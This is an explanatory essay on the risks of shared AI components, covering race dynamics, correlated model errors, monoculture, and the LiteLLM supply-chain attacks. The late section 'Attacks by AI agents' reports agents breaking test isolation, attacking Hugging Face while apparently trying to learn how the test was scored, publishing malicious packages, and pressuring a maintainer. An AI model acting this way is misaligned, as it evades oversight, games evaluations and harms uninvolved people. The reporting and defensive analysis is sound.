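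Laboratories know only part of their rivals' progress, since they can test released models but not unreleased ones. Publishing code or weights helps rivals judge where they stand in the race. That knowledge may raise the risk, separately from any help the components give, though Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one commenter suggested that teams will need some safety for their systems to be effective in the real world. For example, a coding agent that deletes its users' files is both unsafe and a bad product, so even a team that cares only about winning will fix it. If so, the danger in the paper's model is that teams will skip precautions that slow them down and that customers don't notice, such as months of testing for a rare but catastrophic failure.

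The assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster matters most for shared components. If a follower's system can also cause one, the leader's precautions protect people only from the leader's own system. In the two-team example with e = 1, the follower has abandoned all precautions. If it still finishes its system without restoring them, disaster follows unless someone stops it, however careful the leader was.

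The number of developers then matters more than the size of the gaps between them. If ten developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 40 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A wide lead by one developer no longer keeps everyone safe, and releasing dangerous capabilities becomes riskier with every additional user. But shared safeguards also become more valuable, because they reach careless teams as well as the leader. This benefit holds only if users can't easily remove the safeguards, and anyone who has a model's weights can try.

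### Bostrom on openness

Bostrom, who co-wrote the race paper, examined sharing directly four years later in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He expected the short-run effects to be mostly good, because more people could use existing techniques at little cost. He was less sure how openness would affect progress over a few years. Openness saves researchers from duplicating work, but a rule that forced companies to share might reduce what they spend on research.

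Bostrom's main worry was about the period just before someone builds AI that far exceeds human abilities. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front. Bostrom imagined a safety mechanism that takes six months to design and test after the rest of the system works. A developer with a short lead would have to give it up to do that work, or to use a mechanism that makes its AI run a hundred times slower. The more competitors there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

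The measured lags pose a problem for his example. On Epoch's estimates, open-weight models might have caught up with a leader that paused for six months in 2026. Its closed rivals would probably have passed it much sooner, so pausing alone would have put its lead at risk even if nobody had released any weights.

Bostrom also saw that openness could do more harm late than early. Whatever developers publish decades before the critical period will have spread by then anyway, so a project could share at first and stop before that period begins. But a policy that a company can reverse is not a believable promise to share the benefits of advanced AI, and making such a promise was one of the best reasons for openness. When he wrote, the big companies regularly published their research, and OpenAI had openness "built into its brand identity". OpenAI now keeps the weights of its flagship models private.

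His view of sharing depended on what was shared. He considered openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided it did not reveal too much else. He also favoured openness about a project's goals and governance, because competitors who expect to gain from a rival's success have less reason to cut corners. In the race model, this kind of sharing lowers e without narrowing Δ.

### The case for spreading capability

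In the race model, a long lead is good because it leaves time for safety. But the leader could also use that time to gain power over everyone else, and a project that becomes strong enough may be able to ignore its customers or its government. Bostrom accepted that openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. Yann LeCun, Meta's longtime chief AI scientist, went much further in a statement quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. He said that the dangers of a few proprietary systems controlling what people see are considerably greater than any imagined catastrophe from misuse of open ones.

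Bostrom doubted that spreading capability would keep control with the general public. Shared algorithms make computing power more important, and the already rich and powerful can buy the most of it. But if computing power were plentiful and the last obstacle were a single idea, a small group could combine that idea with the shared work and win. He also feared that many independent powers would find it harder to agree on limits, which would be disastrous if some future technology made attack much easier than defence.

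Openness may also help people find faults. A developer soon finds out if its model is less capable than expected, because the model fails at tasks. Feedback about safety is rarer, so Bostrom thought developers could more easily fool themselves about it. He therefore thought safety work would gain more than other work from outside scrutiny. He also expected outsiders to care more about safety relative to performance, since they don't profit from the product. Outsiders who have a model's weights can run tests that its owner would not allow or has not thought of. A company could allow some of this scrutiny without publishing the weights by giving selected researchers deep access, but it would then choose which researchers get it.

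Recent events support both sides. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, as saying that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic, Papadatos, replied that a hospital can't change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders had the same model, but they also had to get the update onto every user's computer.

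One company can't stop others from sharing components by keeping its own private. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, describes how open-weight models became central to Chinese AI after the US restricted chip exports in 2022 and OpenAI released ChatGPT. If American companies published nothing more, they might slow the competitors behind them a little, but developers everywhere could still build on what Chinese companies release.

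## Do systems built from the same parts fail together?

The combined risk from several developers depends on whether their risks are independent. The risks are not fully independent when developers use the same library, dataset or base model, because one fault in the shared part can affect all the developers at once.

Suppose five developers each have a 2 percent chance of a certain failure in any year. If the failures are independent, the probability that all five happen in the same year is 0.02⁵, or 3.2 in a billion. Now suppose a tenth of each developer's risk comes from a component they all use. That component has a 0.2 percent chance of failing each year, and its failure causes all five developers to fail. The chance of a joint failure is then about 1 in 500, more than 600,000 times as high.

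Reliability engineers call this the *beta-factor model* of common-cause failure, the failure of several systems at once because of a part or condition they share. If each system fails with probability p, and β is the fraction of that risk that comes from the common cause, n systems all fail with a probability of about

βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ.

With five systems, the second term is tiny, so nearly all the risk comes from the first. Adding five more developers who use the same component would barely reduce the risk, but halving β would halve it.

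In this example, sharing makes some failures happen at the same time but does not make failures more frequent. The five developers together average one failure every ten years in both cases, and the chance that at least one of them fails in a given year drops slightly with sharing, from 9.6 to 8.9 percent. The model is crude, since a fault in a shared part usually affects some users and not others, and the figure of one-tenth is only an illustration.

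### When everyone adopts the better algorithm

A shared algorithm can do harm even when it works as intended. Algorithmic monoculture is when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that it can lead firms to make worse hires, even if the algorithm is more accurate than any firm's own judgement.

In one model, two firms each want to hire one person. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human reviewer or an algorithm available to both. The firms then hire in a random order, each choosing the highest-ranked candidate who remains on its list.

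Suppose there are three candidates, worth 10, 1 and 0 to either firm. A human reviewer ranks them correctly 80 percent of the time and otherwise puts the best candidate last. The two firms' reviewers make this mistake independently. The algorithm makes the same mistake only 10 percent of the time, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The average value of a firm's hire is then:

| | Rival uses its own reviewer | Rival uses the algorithm |
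|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own reviewer | 5.30 | 4.95 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 5.85 | 5.00 |

The firms face another prisoner's dilemma, because each does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, but if both adopt it, they average 5.00 instead of 5.30. With separate reviewers, the best candidate goes unhired only if both reviewers make the mistake, which happens 4 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent when both firms use the algorithm. The dilemma would disappear if the algorithm were right more than 96 percent of the time.

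Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that the same thing can happen with several standard models of ranking errors, but the losses they calculated were small. In one case the firms' hires were worth about 4 percent less in total. In another, with three firms and four candidates, the average fell from 0.552 to 0.551. With some other patterns of error, monoculture makes no difference, or a firm does better by using the same ranking as its rival.

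*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) examines how large the loss from monoculture could become, which earlier work left open, and concludes that monoculture is "not that bad". *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) also finds that the losses are modest if firms can choose whether to adopt the common algorithm. It argues that one shared algorithm could combine all the information that separate algorithms would have used. In its hiring simulations, a shared algorithm of this kind did best, separate algorithms were a close second, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. The harm therefore comes from losing independent judgements, and firms could avoid it by pooling those judgements, though someone would still have to pay to produce them first.

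### Who gets rejected everywhere

Candidates have a different worry, which is that every employer will reject them for the same bad reason. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, called this *outcome homogenization* and proposed a way to measure it:

H = (share of people whom every system fails) ÷ (product of the systems' separate failure rates).

For example, if two banks each wrongly refuse 10 percent of applicants and their errors are independent, 1 percent of applicants would be wrongly refused by both. If the observed figure is 4 percent, H is 4 divided by 1, or 4. Dividing by the expected rate matters because inaccurate systems would often fail the same people by chance.

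Bommasani and colleagues then tested whether shared components raise H. On three fairness datasets, systems that shared training data reliably failed more of the same people. The effect was generally larger for individuals than for racial groups.

Bommasani and colleagues tested CLIP, which handles images, and RoBERTa, an early language model, and found that sharing a base model did not always raise H. Much depended on how developers adapted the model. Training only a simple final layer on top of a frozen base model led to more similar outcomes than fine-tuning the whole model.

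*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated a job market using 20 newer language models, which scored 60 real résumés against 30 job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. When each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent of applicants received no interview, though some of them may have been unsuited to the job. If the firms had chosen applicants at random, only 0.3 percent would have received none.

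In another simulation, each applicant could accept only one job and each firm kept making offers until it filled its place. When every firm used the same model, applicants who found work got jobs they liked more, because the favoured applicants could choose among many offers and the remaining jobs went to other people. Firms did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model. They did best with the latest model from each of five companies, because these models' accuracy mattered more than the fact that their errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen models.

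### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A company might try to avoid common failures by buying models from several developers. Kim and colleagues tested how much this would help by looking at questions that two models both got wrong. They used answers from 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 on HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford. On HELM, the two models gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, models agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent expected by chance.

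Even unrelated models would tend to agree on wrong answers more often than if they chose at random, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But shared origins also had an effect. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture, after allowing for accuracy and other differences.

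On HELM, accuracy mattered much more to how often models agreed than whether they shared a developer. Two models from the same company agreed only 2.2 percentage points more often than models from different companies. Kim and colleagues' estimates imply that two models agreed 13.5 points more often when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two, so a buyer who chose both for variety would have had no warning that their errors overlapped.

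Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. They compared how often two models agreed with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

A value of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means complete agreement. The researchers' version also takes into account each model's confidence in each answer. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of the trend.

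This is a problem for plans to have one AI check another, including Drexler's proposal for competing services and critics. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without showing them the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the models being judged. For example, the largest Qwen2.5 model marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67 percent of a much larger Llama model's. The Llama model had done better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51 percent to the Qwen model's 41.

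Forecasts show a similar pattern, though the evidence is weaker. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions that people had already forecast on the website Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training left the figure almost unchanged.

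That correlation overstates how much the models have in common. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Two forecasters who guessed close to 50 percent every time would have almost perfectly correlated errors, because both would subtract the same outcome from nearly the same number. The models' forecasts were also much less accurate than the Metaculus community's, so there was a lot of error that could be shared.

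Spiro found no clear sign that these errors had spread to human forecasters. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release, the Metaculus community's forecasts moved towards what the models would have predicted, but they also moved towards the truth. Once Spiro allowed for that, the remaining effect was too small to distinguish from chance. However, the test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size he observed. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, so less experienced people might copy the models more.

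### Forty-eight programs from one specification

Engineers have tried to make software failures independent through *N-version programming*. Separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system runs all of them on each input and accepts the majority's answer. If the programs fail independently, a majority will rarely be wrong. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption with 27 programs written by students at two universities. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict.

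In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI, using the original specification for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Five coding tools, running 23 models between them, tried to write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed a screening test of 200 cases, and the researchers then ran those 48 programs on a million random inputs.

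Twenty-seven of the programs never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Changing the programming language often made no difference. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

Most of these failures came from the same geometric mistake. The specification requires a program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a certain size. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than necessary. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), a circle of radius 5 is enough, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program that makes this mistake will wrongly report that the points do not fit inside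 a circle of radius 6.

The students in 1986 had also struggled with the geometry, so shared training data may not be the main cause. Some tasks are hard for everyone. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses a formula based on work by Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee to show the effect when one AI writes code and another checks it. Let b be the chance that the first makes an error on a given task, and t the chance that the second misses it. Over all tasks, the average chance that an error gets through is

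E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t),

where E means the average and the covariance, Cov(b, t), is positive if both systems tend to struggle with the same tasks. Suppose both have a 1 percent failure rate on the nine-tenths of tasks that are easy and an 11 percent rate on the rest. Each fails 2 percent of the time overall, so independence would predict that 0.04 percent of tasks end with an undetected error. The actual figure is 0.13 percent, more than three times as high, although neither system has influenced the other. Ghanem argues that common training data and models make this worse, because the checker has learned to regard the writer's mistakes as normal. He presents this as a hypothesis that still needs testing across all the stages of building and securing software.

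Voting still reduced failures in Ron and colleagues' experiment, which tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. Single programs failed on an average of 387 inputs per million, compared with 131 for groups of three, and 68 percent of the groups never failed. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

The average overstates the gain for most programs. One very bad program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and without it the average single program would have failed about 173 times. Voting is good at removing a fault that only one program has, but it doesn't help when two of the three share a fault, because they outvote the correct one. The worst 5 percent of programs each failed at least 429 times, and the worst 5 percent of groups each failed at least 419 times. The 11 programs from OpenAI's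 Codex that passed the screening test never failed, so any one of them alone would have done at least as well as any group of three. The researchers tested only one specification and made only one attempt with each combination of tool, model and language.

### Several models from one dataset

Sometimes there is only one good dataset, so developers have to share it. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) shows that several models trained on the same data can still avoid failing the same people, depending on where the errors come from.

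Some errors come from gaps in the data. Suppose one loan applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group of reliable borrowers, and a model will reject the whole group unless its training data includes at least one member. A random sample of 1,000 records has a 37 percent chance of containing nobody from the group. If five banks train on a sample with this gap, they will all reject the same people, and training again on the same records won't help. With 5,000 records, the chance of missing the group falls to 0.7 percent. Cohen and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, no learning method can avoid this need for more data.

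Sharing one dataset can be better than collecting separate ones. If the five banks each collected their own 1,000 records, each would have a 37 percent chance of missing the group, and the chance that all five missed it would be 0.7 percent. If they pooled those records, the chance that all five missed it would still be 0.7 percent, but each bank's own chance would fall to 0.7 percent as well.

Other errors come from random choices in training, such as a model's starting weights. Suppose that on nearly any sample, one training run in ten produces a model that wrongly rejects a particular applicant. If five banks share one trained model, the chance that all five reject her is 10 percent. If each bank trains its own model on the same data with fresh random numbers, the chance falls to about 1 in 100,000. Cohen and colleagues proved that retraining gives this kind of protection if the learning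 method, given the same random numbers, would usually produce the same model from a different sample. Their proofs concern models that answer yes or no, and pretraining a language model five times would be far too expensive for most companies.

### An averaging error in a training library

In October 2024, developers discovered that Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library had been training some models incorrectly. The fault affected *gradient accumulation*, a way to train on a batch of text too large to fit in memory at once. The library processes several small batches in turn, adds up the changes computed from each, and then updates the weights. This should give the same result as processing one large batch.

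The library calculated the average error per token in each small batch and then averaged those averages. That is correct only if the batches contain equal numbers of tokens. Suppose one batch has 100 tokens with an average error of 2, and another has 900 tokens with an average error of 1. The true average is 1.1, but the library's method gives 1.5 because it counts each token in the short batch nine times as much as one in the long batch.

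The fault was easy to miss because nothing crashed and models trained with gradient accumulation still worked. Benjamin Marie, an independent researcher, noticed that gradient accumulation gave different results from training with full batches. Unsloth, a small company that makes fine-tuning software, traced the difference to how the loss was averaged and published a correction. Hugging Face soon corrected its Transformers library too.

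Anyone who installed the new version got the repair without having to understand the problem, but developers who kept an old version or had copied the code into their own projects did not get it. The repair also could not change models already trained with the faulty code. Their developers would have had to train them again, and there was no register of which models the code had affected.

Supporters of common libraries can point to this case, because one person's observation led to a repair for everyone. If each developer had written a private version, many might have made the same mistake and had to find it separately. Bommasani and colleagues also acknowledge that sharing lets the whole field benefit from one improvement. But wide use did not ensure wide testing, because most people who ran the faulty code had no reason to compare it with full-batch training.

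AI coding assistants could make developers rely even more on the same defaults. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied 61,565 programs submitted to 285 competitions on Kaggle, a machine-learning website, from 2019 to mid-2026. Many programs set a *random seed*, an arbitrary number that makes their random steps repeatable. The share of these programs that used the number 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel, rose from about 42 percent when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 to 92 percent by May 2026.

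Burtch also compared the wording of the code with the approach it took to the problem. After ChatGPT's release, the wording became more alike, especially in variable names and the routine code for loading data and drawing charts. He found no clear trend towards similar approaches, and the choice of machine-learning algorithm did not converge. In a separate comparison, competitions with more signs of AI use had slightly more similar approaches, but this difference was about half as large as the difference in wording.

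He suggests that people keep control of the choices they care about and leave the rest to the assistant. A Kaggle competitor, for example, picks the algorithm but doesn't mention the random seed. If he is right, diversity will disappear first in details that nobody thinks about, like the one behind the averaging error in Transformers. But Kaggle rewards people for being different from their rivals, and a programmer who just wants a bug fixed may leave the whole approach to the assistant.

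### When diversity is worth its cost

A shared component may be safer on average but more dangerous when it fails. In the earlier example of five developers, if extra testing cut each one's yearly risk of failure from 2 percent to 0.5 percent and all of the remaining risk were shared, they would have a quarter as many failures on average. But the chance that all five fail in the same year would rise from 3.2 in a billion to 1 in 200.

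Let L be the harm from one developer's failure, and M the extra harm when all five fail together instead of at different times. The expected harm each year is about 0.1L with separate components and 0.025L + 0.005M with the shared one. Separate components are safer only if M is more than 15 times L, and the developers would also have to pay to build and maintain five components instead of one.

For most software, M is small. If every company's photo editor fails on the same day, users can wait for the repair. M is much larger when systems serve as each other's backup. Hospitals that transfer patients when one scheduling system fails have nowhere to send them if a fault stops every hospital's system. M is also larger when one AI monitors another for dangerous behaviour, because a blind spot they share makes the monitor fail when people need it.

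Companies that use the same library can easily add some diversity by installing new versions on different days, so that the first to have trouble can warn the others. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers because it reached them within a short time. Staggering updates would not help with a fault like the one in Transformers, which was present for a long time and caused no obvious trouble.

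Buying a second model from another company costs more, and Kim and Goel's results suggest it may add little independence. Ghanem notes that different vendors often train their models on overlapping public data. For checking code, he recommends tools that work differently, such as rule-based checkers or mathematical proofs that the code meets its specification. These tools catch only certain kinds of fault, and a proof cannot show that the specification itself is wrong. A human reviewer can question the specification, but is no longer an independent check after reading the AI's verdict.

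Ghanem also proposes a test that a company could run before paying for a second model to check the first. The company would measure how often the checker misses the first model's mistakes and how often it misses mistakes from an unrelated source. If it misses 30 percent of the first model's mistakes and 10 percent of the others, errors get through three times as often as they would if the two models failed independently. The company would then probably do better to buy a different kind of checker.

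## What happens when shared code is attacked?

The averaging error in Transformers spread by accident, but attackers can spread malicious code the same way. In a *supply-chain attack*, they tamper with a component that other people trust. The victims then install it themselves, often in a routine update, so one break-in can reach thousands of organisations.

LiteLLM, an open-source library maintained by a company of the same name, was attacked twice in 2026. It translates requests for more than 100 language models into one common format, so developers can switch models without rewriting their programs. To do this, it often stores a company's access keys for several AI providers. *Three's a Crowd* (2026), from the Google-owned cloud security company Wiz, reports that 36 percent of the cloud environments in its data contain LiteLLM.

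### March: a security scanner

Software companies usually automate their releases. A *build system* tests new code, packages it and uploads it to a public site, normally the Python Package Index (PyPI) for Python programs. LiteLLM's build system also ran Trivy, an open-source scanner for known security flaws.

A group called TeamPCP broke into Trivy first. According to Pluto Security's *Analyzing the Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM*, the attackers stole an access token, which works like a password. The Trivy team replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used their remaining access to publish a version of the scanner that stole passwords and keys from any build system that ran it, while the scans still appeared to finish normally.

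Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, explained in *Security Townhall Updates* how the attack probably reached their product. Their build system installed the latest version of Trivy, a code scanner, and ran every step in one shared environment. That environment also held long-lived passwords for publishing releases, so the scanner could read them even though it only needed to read code.

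On 24 March the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, bypassing the build system. The malware collected passwords and keys and sent them to the attackers. PyPI blocked both versions after about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The malware was discovered quickly partly by luck. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that a mistake in the malware made it start copies of itself until one user's computer ran out of memory, and the user traced the problem to LiteLLM.

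The attackers probably got into LiteLLM through Trivy, but nobody has proved it. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) also connects the two attacks, although the build logs BoostSecurity sampled for 19 to 24 March show LiteLLM installing the clean version of Trivy. Australian police have since charged two men they accuse of belonging to TeamPCP.

### October: a key that nobody cancelled

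LiteLLM then rebuilt its release process and began signing some of its releases. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, it let only one account publish them, and that account was tied to a particular laptop in its office.

The next attack began with a mistake on 27 May, when LiteLLM published a configuration file containing the master key to an experimental platform for running AI agents. According to the company's own analysis, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026), the team noticed the error and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key.

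On 10 October an attacker used it to enter the platform and found a token belonging to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub account. The platform needed a token only to propose changes to code, but this one gave control of every LiteLLM repository. The attacker then stole similar tokens from two engineers.

Earlier in the week of the attack, LiteLLM relaxed the laptop rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. Because the new rule counted two accounts as two people, the attacker was able to use the stolen tokens to start the release from one account and approve it from another.

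The malicious LiteLLM version, 1.107.0, was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC on 21 October. Several security companies spotted it within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026). Some ready-to-run copies, called Docker images, remained available for about another hour. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, by Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), traced the thefts to code that ran whenever Python started. The code could therefore steal passwords from an infected computer even if nobody used LiteLLM on it.

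LiteLLM's first explanation of the attack was partly wrong. On the day of the attack, the company suspected a recently repaired flaw in its software and said the tokens had come from logs. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) repeated that account the next day. A day later, LiteLLM published an analysis that traced the attack to the master key.

### Exposure and confirmed harm

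*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites Wiz's estimate that people and automated systems downloaded the October version about 49,000 times. For March, a page on the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC gives 46,996 direct downloads in 46 minutes. Neither figure measures the number of victims, because one company's build system may download the same package hundreds of times and some copies never run.

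The October figure is lower than LiteLLM's normal traffic would suggest. The security company Socket puts its downloads at about 23 million a week, or an average of roughly 237,000 for the time the malicious version was on PyPI. If both counts are right, only about a fifth of downloads in that period were of the malicious version. The comparison is rough because traffic varies during the day, but it suggests that most systems were requesting an older version.

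The evidence of what the March attackers obtained is better. Help Net Security reports that in August the security company Hudson Rock examined a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. Another company, CloudSEK, put the number of exposed organisations at close to 2,500. These figures do not show that anyone broke into those companies, because a contractor's saved login, for example, could put a client's domain in the archive.

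Few organisations have confirmed harm. CurrentStack's *When the LLM Gateway Is Compromised* (2026) cites a TechCrunch story in which Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train AI models, said it had suffered a cyberattack tied to the March compromise. After the October attack, Wiz saw the attacker testing stolen Amazon cloud logins within hours to see which AI models the logins could reach. Criminals use such logins to run AI models at the victims' expense. In a few cases the attacker also looked up the victim's users and permissions. But Martin reported that, as of 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to that release.

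More harm may come to light later. G DATA (2026) warns that thieves may wait before using stolen credentials, and notes that the names of companies exposed in the March attack became public only about five months later, in CloudSEK's report.

### When developers copy a flaw

An attacker can exploit a serious flaw already in a component without tampering with it. Serving software often divides its work among several processes that send one another messages. Some Python programs encode these messages with *pickle*, a format for saving Python objects. A pickled message can contain instructions that the computer carries out when it opens the message, so anyone who can send one to the process may be able to run code on the server.

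In 2024 the security company Oligo found this flaw in Meta's Llama Stack, a set of tools for building applications with Meta's models, and Meta fixed it. Oligo later found nearly the same code in serving software from Nvidia, Microsoft and the start-up Modular, and in the open-source projects vLLM and SGLang. In November 2025 Oligo named the pattern "ShadowMQ". Developers had copied code between projects, sometimes noting the source in a comment. For example, SGLang had adapted the relevant file from vLLM, and Modular had borrowed from both.

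As with the averaging error in Transformers, fixing the code in one project did not fix the copies in others. After Meta fixed Llama Stack, every other project kept the flaw until somebody found it there too. Some projects still had no complete fix when Oligo published its findings.

### Models that can run code when opened

Many developers also save model weights with pickle, so opening a downloaded model can run a program hidden in the file. Nguyen and colleagues studied what happens after a security scanner warns about such files, starting with 16,977 models on Hugging Face that the security company Protect AI had flagged. Some could run code when loaded, while others contained a backdoor in the network's structure or unsafe operations that would run when the model was used.

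The researchers searched GitHub for the models' names and found 3,757 of them, or 22.1 percent, in at least one project. More than 5,000 repositories referred to a flagged model. The models had also spread through 419 fine-tuned descendants, 185 software packages and more than 1,200 public applications.

They then used a program to find recurring patterns in how Python code handled the flagged models. None of the patterns included checking who had made the model or whether someone had altered it. Developers often relied on the default settings of the library that loaded the file, and some turned off its protections.

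These results do not mean that 5,000 projects were running malware. A flagged file may be able to carry harmful code but contain none, and a project that mentions a model may never load it. Some developers may also check their models in ways too unusual to appear in a recurring pattern. Still, thousands of projects referred to the models despite public warnings.

### Attacks by AI agents

AI agents have also attacked the shared pool. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the test involved about 1,200 agents. They were supposed to be isolated from one another but exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim was to find out how the test was scored.

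In another case, an Anthropic model placed a malicious package on PyPI. G DATA reports that the package stayed there for less than an hour and infected 15 systems. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during security tests that the company had set up incorrectly. LiteLLM's attackers also used PyPI. Because PyPI is public, a mistake in one laboratory's test could reach people who had no connection with it.

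Agents may also target the people who approve changes. In a 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent pressured an open-source maintainer. Such pressure has worked for human attackers. XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many versions of Linux, had a single overworked maintainer. After several online accounts complained about his slow progress, he shared control of the project with a helpful volunteer. That volunteer later added a backdoor, which a Microsoft engineer discovered in March 2024 after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than usual.

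### Pinning versions and waiting

A developer can *pin* a dependency by naming the exact version to install instead of accepting the newest. LiteLLM's official Docker image was unaffected by the March attack because it used pinned versions. But some developers who had never chosen LiteLLM were exposed because another package, such as an agent framework, installed the latest version for them. Pinning also has to cover these indirect, or transitive, dependencies, and an AI system can have thousands.

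A version number is also a weak pin if someone can change which code it refers to. In the Trivy attack, TeamPCP moved nearly all the version labels of one Trivy tool to malicious code, so users who had chosen an old label still received the malware. A *hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, gives better protection because any change to the file produces a different hash.

Pinned software keeps its old flaws until someone updates it, so a company must still decide when to accept a new version. After the March attack, Dholakia and Jaff planned a waiting period before LiteLLM upgraded to new versions of the packages it uses. A one-day delay would have kept LiteLLM's own users from installing the malicious releases in both March and October. ITmedia's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体* (2026) reports GMO Flatt Security's claim that no customers using its three-day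 quarantine suffered harm in October. GMO Flatt sells the service, but its claim is plausible because the malicious package was available only briefly.

Waiting works only if somebody else finds the problem in the meantime. Automated scanners can find it without running the package for real work, as the six-minute detection in October suggests, but they are less reliable against a patient attacker. The XZ Utils backdoor was in published versions for about a month, so a three-day wait would not have stopped it. Waiting also delays urgent repairs, so companies need a way to let those through without also admitting malware that an attacker has labeled urgent.

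### A genuine signature on a malicious release

A *digital signature* lets a user check that a file came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has changed it since. This helps against the method used in March, when the attackers uploaded packages without going through LiteLLM's build system. If LiteLLM had signed its releases and users had checked the signatures, the missing signature would have been a warning.

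In October, the malicious version of LiteLLM carried a genuine signature. The attacker had redirected the release process to a repository whose name differed from the real one by a hyphen, and LiteLLM's own pipeline "built, signed and published" the code from there (LiteLLM, 2026). A signature identifies the process that produced a file, but it doesn't show whether the right person controlled that process.

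Since November, LiteLLM has signed releases without a permanently stored key. Instead, the build system proves its identity each time and receives a temporary key. Attackers have no long-lived key to steal, but they can still get a valid signature if they control the build system.

Checking the origin of the code would have been more useful in October. Help Net Security reports that the build records for one of the Docker images named the lookalike repository. An automatic check that accepted only the real repository could have stopped the release, provided the attacker couldn't switch the check off.

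*Reproducible builds* allow a more independent test, in which someone outside the company rebuilds the package from the public source code and checks that it matches the published file. The official source code for version 1.107.0 was clean, but the package on PyPI contained three extra files, so this comparison would have exposed the attack. After March, LiteLLM had compared 20 earlier PyPI releases with their source code in a similar way and found no tampering.

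Reproducible builds don't protect against malicious code in the public source, because any rebuild from that source will include it too. They also don't work for trained weights, which nobody can reproduce exactly.

### Inventories and safer files

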